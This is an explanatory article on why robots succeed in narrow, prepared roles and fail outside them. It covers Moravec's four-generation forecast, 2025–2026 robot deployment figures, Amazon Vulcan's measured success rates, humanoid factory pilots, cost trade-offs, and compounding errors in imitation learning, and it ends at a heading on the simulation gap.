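# Depending on Robots That Work Well Only at Specialised Tasks

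## The forecast and where it comes from

A robot is a machine that moves or handles physical things under the control of a program. In 1961, General Motors began using one of the first factory robots, a hydraulic arm called the Unimate, to lift aluminium parts, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's Encyclopædia Britannica article *robotics* (2003). Most working robots since then have also done one job, or a few closely related jobs, in a place arranged for them. Researchers have meanwhile hoped for a machine that could enter an ordinary kitchen or warehouse and do whatever needed doing there.

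Some forecasters expect a long wait for general-purpose robots. Their forecast combines four claims: robots will become competent in narrow roles, they will remain unreliable outside those roles, this will last for years or decades, and people will come to depend on the robots during that time.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because none of them follows from the others. A factory may have excellent welding robots but hardly depend on them, because it still employs enough skilled welders that losing the robots would disrupt work for only a week. Robots might fail outside their usual jobs today but stop failing within three years, which would make the forecast right about 2026 and wrong about the future. People can also depend heavily on something reliable, such as piped water, which works nearly everywhere. The forecast is worth examining because it combines dependence with unreliability,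 so that people would rely on machines that cannot cope when circumstances change.

### A working vocabulary

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates most of the terms. It is a specialised robot, meaning one that engineers have built, programmed or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, usually in surroundings arranged for it. Its operating domain is the stated set of places, objects and conditions in which it should work, such as dry indoor floors with no loose cables. If someone lays a tasselled rug in the hall, the robot may jam on the fringe, although a person pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner would barely notice the change. Brittleness is this kind of sharp fall in performance after a small change. Freeing the wheels is an intervention, which is any occasion on which a person must help, correct, restart or replace the robot.

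A robot's fallback is whatever people, skills, equipment or other machines can take over when it stops. Dependence is the loss that the fallback can't make up. A household with a broom and somebody able to sweep loses very little when its cleaning robot stops. A hospital that let its porters go after buying self-driving linen carts would lose a good deal more. The robots also need people for exceptions, repairs and supplies.

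A general-purpose robot is meant by its makers to do many different tasks in places that nobody has prepared for it. It need not look like a person, and a humanoid robot is not necessarily general-purpose. Market Business News describes a ten-month pilot in 2025 in which Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, did a highly specialised job at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It fetched and positioned sheet-metal parts for welding, with extra safety barriers and partitions in place.

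General-purpose work requires transfer, the ability to keep performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Engineers now often start from a robot foundation model, a neural network trained on broad data from many robots and tasks. They use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data from one task or site. In results published in September 2026, Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. The company counted only finished tasks as successes and reported a 56% success rate, compared with 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

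A film of a moving robot rarely shows who or what is controlling it. A scripted machine repeats a stored sequence of motions, as the Unimate did. In remote operation, a person controls the machine from a distance. In remote assistance, the robot controls its own movements while a person answers its questions or approves a plan. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person steering it. One product can combine these modes. 1X advertises its home robot NEO with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores.

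*From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, reports that 38% of the teams at the 2026 humanoid half marathon in Beijing used fully autonomous navigation. A spectator would have had trouble telling which teams these were. Whether a robot is autonomous matters for the forecast's claims about competence. When a remotely driven robot folds a shirt, it provides good evidence about its arms and hands but almost none about whether it could fold the shirt alone.

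### Moravec's four generations

Moravec, who took charge of Carnegie Mellon University's mobile robot laboratory in 1980, made an early and unusually exact version of the forecast. He predicted a "universal robot", a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that would run different programs for different chores, much as a personal computer runs different programs to process data. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) allotted a decade to each of four generations of these robots. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) matched each generation to an animal and an amount of computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory.

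He revised the scheme's dates in the 2003 encyclopaedia article and again in *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008. The computing power figures in the table are from the 2000 version.

| Generation | Comparable animal | Computing power | New ability | Dates given in 1991 | Dates given in 2003 | Dates given in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Runs a program for almost any simple chore | 2000–2010 | Around 2020 | By 2010 |
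| Second | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | Within a decade of the first | None |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in simulation | 2020–2030 | By 2040 | None |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million MIPS | Abstracts and reasons | 2030–2040 | Before 2050 | By 2040 |

The first generation matches the modern forecast. Moravec wrote in 2000 that these robots would "handle only contingencies explicitly covered in their current application programs", and that they would work badly or stop when circumstances changed. His example in 1991 was a robot that bangs its elbow on a cupboard while chopping beef for Stroganoff. The owner of a first-generation robot has to find it another place to work or beg the software company for a fix.

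Each later generation deals with the elbow better. A second-generation robot's program contains alternatives at every step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative has a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weights of the choices that led to it, and a task done efficiently raises them, so after enough collisions the robot switches to the other hand. A third-generation robot first practices the recipe many times in a simulated kitchen, so the collisions it learns from are simulated. A fourth-generation robot combines such a simulator with a reasoning program that can draw general conclusions from what the simulator represents.

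Moravec expected robotics to begin overtaking the information industry even while the first generation of robots remained rigid, because so much physical work was waiting in businesses, streets, fields and homes. In his 1991 essay, he also wrote that the machines "will become indispensable". He reasoned that human minds evolved to hold the skills and memories of Stone Age life, and that people have coped with ten thousand years of growing complexity by moving more and more essential activity outside their heads, into division of labour, written records and, lately, machines.

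Moravec differed more from today's forecasters on how long this stage would last. In his 1991 timetable, the rigid first generation lasts about ten years before learning robots replace it, and human-level machines follow about two decades after the learning robots. Anyone who expects specialised robots to remain the norm for several decades is applying his description of the first generation to a much longer period than he did.

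Moravec's forecast ends with humans in retirement. In the Scientific American version, whole corporations run without human employees or investors, though people keep a central part in writing the laws that govern them. Their descendants stop working in the present sense and fill their days with social, recreational and artistic pursuits, like "today's comfortable retirees". The 2000 version is less reassuring. People can probably arrange a comfortable retirement "before we fade away", with "tame" superintelligences to protect and support them for a while, if somebody plans the relationship in advance and maintains it diligently. But the future belongs to "wild" intelligences outside human control. Moravec regarded these as humanity's children and was not much alarmed. In both versions, people end up completely dependent on machines, which are no longer limited ones.

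### His argument, and how it has fared

Two premises carry the timetable. Computing power sets the pace of robotics, and abilities arrive in roughly the order in which evolution produced them.

To forecast the pace, Moravec had to compare the processing power of brains and computers. He started with the retina, whose circuitry biologists understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, some ten times a second, for a total of ten million detections per second. He estimated from his work on robot vision that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so it should need some 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. He called the extrapolation risky,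 and his 1991 estimate for the brain had been ten times lower.

He estimated that the computers of 1999 were a million times less powerful than the human brain, a gap that would take about twenty doublings to close. The computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, so at those rates twenty doublings would take between twenty and thirty years.

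The history of robotics lent this some support. From 1960 to 1990, the computers that controlled research robots stayed at around one MIPS because researchers kept switching to cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In 1980, a robot called the Stanford Cart still took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. When the available computing power rose a thousandfold in the 1990s, robots began to map and navigate unfamiliar offices.

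The premise about order rests on the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perceiving and acting. Animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it. Moravec therefore proposed to build robot minds from the bottom up, as nature had. He also plotted the memory of large computers against the nervous systems of increasingly complex animals and found that a decade of engineering matched about a hundred million years of evolution. This comparison is the weakest part of the case, because his pairing of bits with neurons was arbitrary, as he conceded, and because a robot's skills do not follow from the size of its memory.

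Computers became powerful enough on Moravec's schedule, but the robots he forecast did not appear. By his own figures, a $1,099 laptop ran at about 10,000 MIPS by 2008, twice what he had assigned to the lizard in 2000. In his 2008 article, he kept 2010 as the date for the first generation but raised its requirement to 20,000 MIPS, though a few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000. No broadly competent universal robot had appeared by 2010, or by 2020, the more cautious date he had given in 2003. Robots that finish 56% of three household chores in 2026 do not yet meet his description of a machine that one can program for almost any simple chore.

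Moravec has two defences. First, he noted that commercial mobile robots tend to use techniques about a decade after they first appear in the laboratory, and that most industrial robots in 2008 still ran on processors of less than 1,000 MIPS. Such a lag would excuse the missed forecast for 2010, though hardly the sixteen years since. Second, he said in 2008 that he would be proved wrong if particular human or animal skills still eluded robots after their computers matched the whole brain. The lack of a lizard-level robot is weaker evidence against him than that would be, and because the chips that run neural networks are not rated by instructions in his sense, their specifications alone cannot show whether computers have reached that point. The missed forecast does count against any plan that treats processing speed as a sufficient guide to dates. Robot makers now also complain of a shortage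 of data. Hindustan Times quotes William Shi, who heads the European operations of the Shanghai manufacturer AgiBot, as saying "we have a big lack of data". Moravec foresaw some of this, since he expected the third generation's simulators to occupy thousands of programmers and "experience-gathering robots", but his curves of computing power do not account for it.

The forecast also got the order of arrival wrong. Robot makers already make heavy use of rehearsal in simulation, which belongs to the third generation on his list, yet the resulting robots often behave like the first generation. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" that superbly performs a routine it has practised in simulation but falls over when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. Reasoning, the last item on the list, has come before dependable housework. Astra, a language model that OpenAI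 did not design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when somebody connects it to a robot arm and feeds it video from the robot's point of view.

Astra counts only partly against Moravec. He expected the conventional AI industry to perfect reasoning separately, and said in 1991 that the programs of forty years later should be "quite superhuman" at it. His mistake was to think camera data too voluminous and noisy for reasoning programs. He believed they would have to wait until third-generation robots could supply a tidy description of the scene. He also had little faith in neural networks, the method that made it possible to skip that step. In 1991 he listed them among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then bog down, and in 2003 he still thought more specialised learning systems were usually faster and better.

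Moravec's account of the rigid first-generation robot has held up much better than his predicted dates. In 2003 he wrote that techniques for recognising objects, navigating and planning worked in some narrow contexts but failed in more general ones. His examples were factory carts that followed wires buried in concrete and an office mail robot that followed a line sprayed on the floor. About 3,000 of the mail robots had sold since the late 1970s. The best mobile robots could run faultlessly for years on a prearranged route, but could get lost if someone moved a bar code. He found that customers wanted at least six months between mistakes.

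### The robot population in 2026

Nearly all industrial robots are still specialised machines. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release of 24 September 2026. That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Moravec estimated in 2003 that industry had put about a million robot arms and self-guided vehicles to work over five decades.

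Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, which draws on the federation's data, reports that 59% of the new robots went into handling materials and tending other machines, and 16% into welding and soldering. Outside the factory, suppliers sold an estimated 199,000 service robots for transport, hospitality and cleaning in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*.

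Humanoids are the most visible attempt at a general-purpose robot, but counts of them vary widely. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold. The research firm Omdia put shipments at roughly 13,000, as Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Robotics and Automation News (2026) carried an estimate from Counterpoint Research of about 16,000 installations, and IDC's count exceeded 18,000.

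Differing definitions explain part of the spread. The federation excludes consumer and military robots and requires a humanoid to operate autonomously in an environment designed for people. It doesn't require legs, but the Chinese manufacturer Unitree does, and Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* reports Unitree's complaint that its larger rival, AgiBot, counts machines on wheels.

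Shipment figures for the first half of 2026 are higher but still vary widely by source. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a count of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000.

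How these robots are used matters more to the forecast than how many there are. Counterpoint attributes 33.6% of the shipments to entertainment and performance and 27% to data production and research, so about three in five humanoids were used to put on shows, as laboratory equipment or to generate training data for other robots. Another 19% went to guiding and serving the public, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received roughly 3,900 humanoids in half a year. At the 2025 rate, factories install some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in that time. IDC reports a similar pattern for 2025, with performances, education, data collection and guided tours making up more than 85% of deployments.

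TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) appears to conflict with Counterpoint, because it puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%. The conflict is probably smaller than it seems, since "commercial" could well include robots hired to dance at shop openings.

Reports from buyers support the more modest reading. A commentator in Fortune (2026) called humanoids expensive to make, fragile in use and dependent on highly structured surroundings. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that the carmakers running pilots had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of them in their plants.

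## Why robots succeed in narrow roles

Specialised robots do well in jobs where people can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, small errors do no harm, and somebody can take over whatever the robot can't manage. Mowing a lawn is one such job. The owner lays a boundary wire around the grass, the robotic mower returns on Tuesday to cut any strip it missed on Monday, and a person carries it out if it gets stuck in a flower bed.

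Arranging the surroundings reduces the variation a robot has to handle. A welding arm never needs to search for a car door if a fixture holds every door in the same position. When a task tolerates errors, the robot can be less reliable, because it can try again after a miss. Handing over failures lets a robot handle only the easy cases. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, relies on this for the company's warehouse robot Vulcan. He told CNBC that "it would never happen" if Vulcan had to do all of the stowing and picking, as quoted in RetailWire's *Amazon Vulcan Robot*.

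### Why moving is easier than handling

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. A moving robot mostly avoids contact, so it has no contact forces to control. Driving skills learned in simulation also transfer to the real world more reliably than grasping skills do.

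Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, and most of them move goods. Only a few thousand are arms that pick up products or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics business. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose low robots avoid the problem of handling individual products. They drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker, who still works out how to grip a book or a bottle of shampoo.

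Amazon's newer Proteus needs less preparation. It uses sensors to steer around obstacles, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. By June 2026 it was hauling carts of nearly 400 kg around the docking areas of 25 American warehouses, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*.

Robots can navigate even in places that haven't been prepared for them. Hydrus, a $45,000 submersible, inspects pipes and seabeds on its own at depths of up to 300 metres, though its battery lasts only two hours. Open water makes navigation easier because there is little to hit and a slightly crooked path still produces usable video. Mistakes matter more on streets. Rivière and Denain report that wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road, where a fault that would be harmless elsewhere becomes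 a hazard.

### Epoch AI's ratings

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assigned each of 14 tasks to one of five categories of maturity. They counted only autonomous robots, which excluded most working industrial robots because these follow scripts or a remote driver. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its success rate and failures, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, and how well it handled new places and objects.

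| Category | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
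| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or a limited way | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

All three navigation tasks reached at least the pilot stage, but of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only picking and placing did. A different robot set the standard for each task, so the table does not describe any one machine. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own demonstrations.

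Some of the ratings are low because the tasks were strictly defined. The furniture task required a robot to build a model it had never trained on. In the closest attempt, at Berkeley, a robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing.

The cable task shows how much the surroundings matter, since a robot may be ready for a battery line long before it can repair a computer. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability, at human speed, for humanoids that plug cable connectors into battery packs, even though the cables twist and sag. Rivière and Denain still placed cable work in the second-lowest category because no robot had tried to wire the cramped inside of a PC case.

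The top rating for picking and placing needs more scrutiny. The task's definition required over 99% reliability, and Rivière and Denain concluded from interviews with roboticists that warehouse robots achieved it. But Amazon's engineers had already published lower figures for Vulcan, the main example.

### Vulcan in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon keeps its stock in fabric shelving units called pods, whose small bins have elastic bands across the front. Its Vulcan robot comes in two versions, one that stows items in the bins and one that picks them out.

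*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a stowing process in which a person checks each item for damage, rejects anything unsuitable, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robot cells. Each cell keeps up to 32 items in a rack. Cameras scan the pod, software estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin, and a matching program pairs an item with a bin. One machine turns the item to the right angle while another pulls the bands aside. The main arm then pushes the bin's contents out of the way with a thin metal plank, and small conveyor belts in its gripper feed the item in. The engineers chose several specialised machines over fewer versatile ones because each would be more reliable at its own step and they could work at the same time.

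Human observers checked 100,000 attempts and found that the robot stowed the item correctly in 85.86%. In another 9.31% it failed to fit the item in but kept hold of it, so it lost only time. The other 4.83% were defects that a person might have to fix, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robot did best when a bin already had room, succeeding 90.72% of the time, but only 66.67% when it first had to sweep other items aside. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

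The claim of 99% reliability therefore holds only on a generous definition of success. Even if wasted attempts don't count as failures, only about 95% of attempts ended without a defect. The robot avoided damaging anything in 99.76% of attempts. The roboticists may have meant something closer to that, or they may have been thinking of other machines. Vulcan may also have improved since early 2025.

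The picking version had similar trouble. Huxiu reports that between January and March 2025 it extracted an item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%). Software also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not plan a pick. If both figures describe the same stream of requests, the robot completed about 73% of them. Handovers also add to the traffic on the warehouse floor, because the pod has to make an extra trip to a human worker.

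A robot this fallible can still be useful because Amazon gives it the shelves that people find hardest to reach. Amazon said when it announced Vulcan in May 2025 that the robot could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, about as fast as its staff. Vulcan works on the top rows, about 8 feet up, where employees need a step ladder, and on the rows just above the floor. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would let people stow 4.5% faster overall. Amazon expects to more than double its fleet of robot arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

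A narrow role does not guarantee success, even for a company with Amazon's experience. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. Amazon did not explain in the note why it had stopped using the system.

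### Boxes, towels and car parts

Boston Dynamics sells a robot called Stretch that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers, including at the clothing company GAP's warehouses. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000 and works faster than people. Stretch is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

Dyna Robotics has found a similarly uniform task in commercial laundry. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 failed, but a badly folded towel can simply be refolded.

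In a separate test, Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. But the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so at that ratio a person would take about a minute per napkin. Either the fold was elaborate or the speed estimate is too high.

Figure 02 had less room for error in its pilot at BMW's Spartanburg plant. Its only task throughout was to place sheet-metal parts, three at a time, on a welding fixture with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. BMW Group chose the body shop because it was already highly automated, and Market Business News reports that the preparations included better 5G coverage.

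BMW says the pilot lasted ten months, while Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives eleven. Torka's later BMW release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, includes both durations, the longer one in a quotation from Figure's chief executive. The companies agree that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. At ten hours a day, five days a week, that is 25 weeks of work, which fits Figure's mention of six months of daily running. Preparation and testing presumably took much of the remaining time.

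Figure set a target of more than 99% correct placements per shift, with no human interventions. It has not published the rates the robot achieved, but it says the forearm was the part that failed most often. Each load of three parts was supposed to take 84 seconds, but 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is an average of one load every 150 seconds. The robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so the totals don't show whether it was fast enough. Its successor, Figure 03, now sorts parts into trolleys at Spartanburg, and a BMW vice president admits that such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

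ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings, has adapted 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load parts at 15 workstations. At first their hands could not hold the parts steadily. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they needed about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated changes to the software and grip force. The robots now succeed more than 98% of the time with parts that have an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres. A loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm.

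Long hours can make up for slow work. A robot that takes 37.5 seconds per part and runs for 20 hours loads 1,920 parts, as many as a person who takes 15 seconds per part and works for eight hours without a break. This helps only if the rest of the line also runs at night. The Kuavos have worked far fewer hours so far. City News Service reports a total of about 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts after a year. If those hours cover the whole group, each robot averaged about 67 hours.

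### What it costs to change jobs

ZhaoFeng's robots are slower than both the workers and the fixed arms, but City News Service argues that their appeal is their flexibility. Small and medium-sized manufacturers often switch their lines from one process to another, and a conventional arm cannot go straight back to work after a change of tools.

Whether a dedicated machine or a flexible robot is cheaper depends on how many units it handles. To use invented figures, suppose a dedicated machine costs $200,000 to set up for a product and $0.05 per unit, while a flexible robot costs $20,000 to set up and $0.25 per unit. For *n* units, the dedicated machine costs 200,000 + 0.05*n* dollars and the flexible robot costs 20,000 + 0.25*n* dollars. The two are equal when 0.20*n* = 180,000, or *n* = 900,000. The flexible robot is cheaper below that number and the dedicated machine is cheaper above it.

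| Units of one product | Dedicated machine | Flexible robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $205,000 | $45,000 |
| 900,000 | $245,000 | $245,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $300,000 | $520,000 |

The threshold applies to each product separately, so a factory's total output can be misleading. For example, a firm might make five products in runs of 200,000, for a total of a million units. If every product needs a new set-up, dedicated machines cost the firm $1.05 million and flexible robots cost $350,000.

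Real flexible robots may compare less favourably than this. Practice such as the Kuavos' 15,000 grasps adds to the set-up cost, and every human intervention adds to the cost per unit. Both lower the threshold at which the dedicated machine becomes cheaper.

On this reasoning, large plants should keep dedicated machines for products they make in great numbers and use flexible robots for the remaining jobs. BMW seems to agree, since it describes humanoids as a complement to its existing automation. However, Rivière and Denain describe the view that factories have already split their work between specialised machines and people who supply judgement, leaving few jobs that need only better robot hands. They also give the reply that cheaper, more general robots could bring automation to smaller operations that can't justify a custom assembly line.

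Small firms with changing products have the most to gain from a flexible robot, provided that it can learn each new product cheaply. ZhaoFeng's robots handle more than ten types of part, which is encouraging, but all the parts suit the same kind of grasp and fall within one range of sizes. A firm that switched from bearings to soft packaging might have to pay for training the robots again.

Homes have extremely small volumes of work. A household that folds ten pieces of laundry a day would take nearly 250 years to fold 900,000. A single-purpose home robot can still be worth buying if it needs almost no set-up in each home and its maker can spread development costs over many buyers, as happened with robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Automating most other chores would require a robot that can do many of them. Rivière and Denain think such a robot could have a large market even at around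 $20,000 if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. An American household that pays a cleaner the average $175 a week would recover that price in a little over two years.

However, a home lacks most of what helps a robot in a warehouse. People move furniture and buy new pans, and the only person available to take over from the robot is the owner, who bought it to avoid the work. Speed is less important than in a warehouse, because a robot can spend all afternoon on the laundry while everyone is out. But a home robot has a greater need to cope with unfamiliar things, and robots still often failed at this in Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes.

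### Does the robot need a human shape?

Most car plants have aisles, shelf heights and handles that suit people, and rebuilding such a plant for conventional automation often costs more than the machine itself, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz. A humanoid robot could in principle start work without much of that cost because its proportions are roughly human. BMW's experience gives this some support, since movements trained in the laboratory became stable shift work faster than the company expected.

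Even there, the saving was incomplete because the plant had to put up barriers and partitions for a robot that did one job. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" when simpler machines could do the same repetitive work. Rivière and Denain also find that the human shape is rarely the best for industrial jobs.

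Nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid on a production line pays for itself. In a study, the firm NEXERY estimates that one system costs between 2.2 and 4.9 million Czech crowns, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. It predicts that the price will fall to about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade, and that buyers with labour-intensive operations will then recover the cost within a year. That forecast depends on motors, sensors, computers and batteries becoming much cheaper. Renault is nevertheless counting on the price falling. It plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, although it says that human dexterity remains irreplaceable.

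Existing buildings give robots more reason to have arms and hands than legs. A robot may need human reach to take a part from a rack, but it can cross a flat factory floor on wheels. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, says that hands are useful in factories but that "it's not clear that legs are", and his company is testing robots that have arms and hands but do not walk. BMW has also moved to a robot with a human-like body on wheels for its second humanoid pilot, at Leipzig. Legs make more sense in a house with stairs, because the owner is unlikely to rebuild it to suit a robot.

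## Why robots fail outside the task they were trained for

Dyna's robot folds towels well partly because the towels it gets in a commercial laundry are much the same all day. Such a robot can fail when faced with new objects, new places, familiar objects in new states, or new tasks. Suppose engineers have trained a towel-folding robot on dry white hand towels from one hotel, at one table, under one fixed camera.

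A black bath sheet would be a new object for this robot. It is heavier than the usual hand towels, it hangs over the edge of the table, and its corners are further apart than the robot's hands ever had to reach in training. If the hotel sends its usual hand towels to a second laundry, only the place is new. The table there might be five centimetres higher, so a motion that ended just above the old surface would push the gripper into the new one, and the afternoon sun may throw shadows that look like creases.

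A robot may fail when an object is in a new state, such as when a towel is damp or knotted around another one. This is easy to overlook because the towel and the room are both familiar. Similarly, a robot that can put a plate into an empty dishwasher may have no clear path for its hand when the rack is nearly full. Amazon's Vulcan robot, for example, failed far more often in crowded bins than in bins with room to spare.

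The task changes if the hotel wants its towels rolled or starts sending fitted sheets. The robot may still find and grip a corner, but nobody has shown it what to do next.

Some changes belong to more than one kind. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) gives an example from Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist. A robot that has learnt to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles. It now faces both a new object and a new task, because it has to undo buckles to open the backpack.

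The amount of training a robot needs to handle something new varies. At a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, the robot maker Galbot has to retrain its machine for every new item on the shelves, which it says takes five minutes. The start-up Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. According to Understanding AI, companies that deploy humanoids look for jobs that are too varied for conventional automation but that current AI can still handle.

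### Scripts and imitation

Scripted robots have the simplest failure, which is that they repeat the same movements even when an object has moved. To fold a towel, a program might move the gripper to a fixed point, close it, lift it 40 centimetres and swing the arm over. If the towel lies four centimetres to the left, the gripper closes on air and the arm goes through the rest of the fold empty. An engineer can add a sensor and a rule for an empty gripper, but each rule covers only one anticipated event. Ten conditions that can each be normal or abnormal produce 1,024 combinations. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, observes that fixed programs break down in any setting that changes from day to day.

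Imitation learning avoids the need to write rules. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the motions. Engineers then train a neural network, called a policy, to produce the person's motion when it receives a similar image.

Skilled people rarely fumble, so the recordings used to train a robot contain few fumbles. If the robot grips a towel one centimetre from the corner, the towel hangs slightly askew, and the next image differs a little from any in the recordings. The robot's next motion is therefore a little less accurate, which leaves the towel further askew. After several such motions, the robot is in a situation that its teacher never showed it.

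Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic result on these compounding errors:

J(robot) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

T is the number of steps in the task, each a single choice of action. ε (epsilon) is the probability that the robot's choice differs from the teacher's, measured in the situations that arise when the teacher does the job. J is the expected total cost over all T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The T² arises because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability of about ε each time, and can spoil at most T steps.

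The table uses an ε of 0.001, or one mistake in a thousand choices. Its figures are for a teacher that never fails and a loss of 1 for each failed step.

| Steps in the task (T) | Expected failed steps if each mistake spoils one step | Expected failed steps if a mistake spoils every step from then on | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

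In the third column, about 10% of 100-step folds go wrong, and each of those loses about 51 steps on average. With 200 steps, about 18% go wrong and each loses about 104. Doubling the length of the task nearly doubles the chance of a mistake and doubles the number of steps each mistake loses, so the average number of steps lost per fold almost quadruples.

This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do behave this way, but a robot that drops a towel on the table can often pick it up again. Their second theorem covers such cases. If the teacher could take over after any single mistake and finish the job at an extra cost of no more than u, the limit becomes J(teacher) + uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. But ε must now be the robot's error rate in the situations it gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.

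To lower that rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot attempts the task, and the teacher supplies the correct action for every situation the robot reached. Engineers add these actions to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

For the towel robot, DAgger would mean recording how the teacher rescues a slipped corner. It would not help with a towel that has fallen behind the table, because the teacher could not retrieve it with the robot's arms either. In that case u, the added cost of one mistake when the teacher takes over afterwards, would be nearly as large as T, the number of steps in the task. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) studies another way to limit compounding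 errors, but it requires an exact description of how each action changes the world, which nobody has for damp cotton.

Long tasks go wrong even in the robot's usual surroundings because errors compound. Moving the robot to another laundry is worse, because the first image may already be unlike anything in its training recordings.

### The gap between simulation and reality

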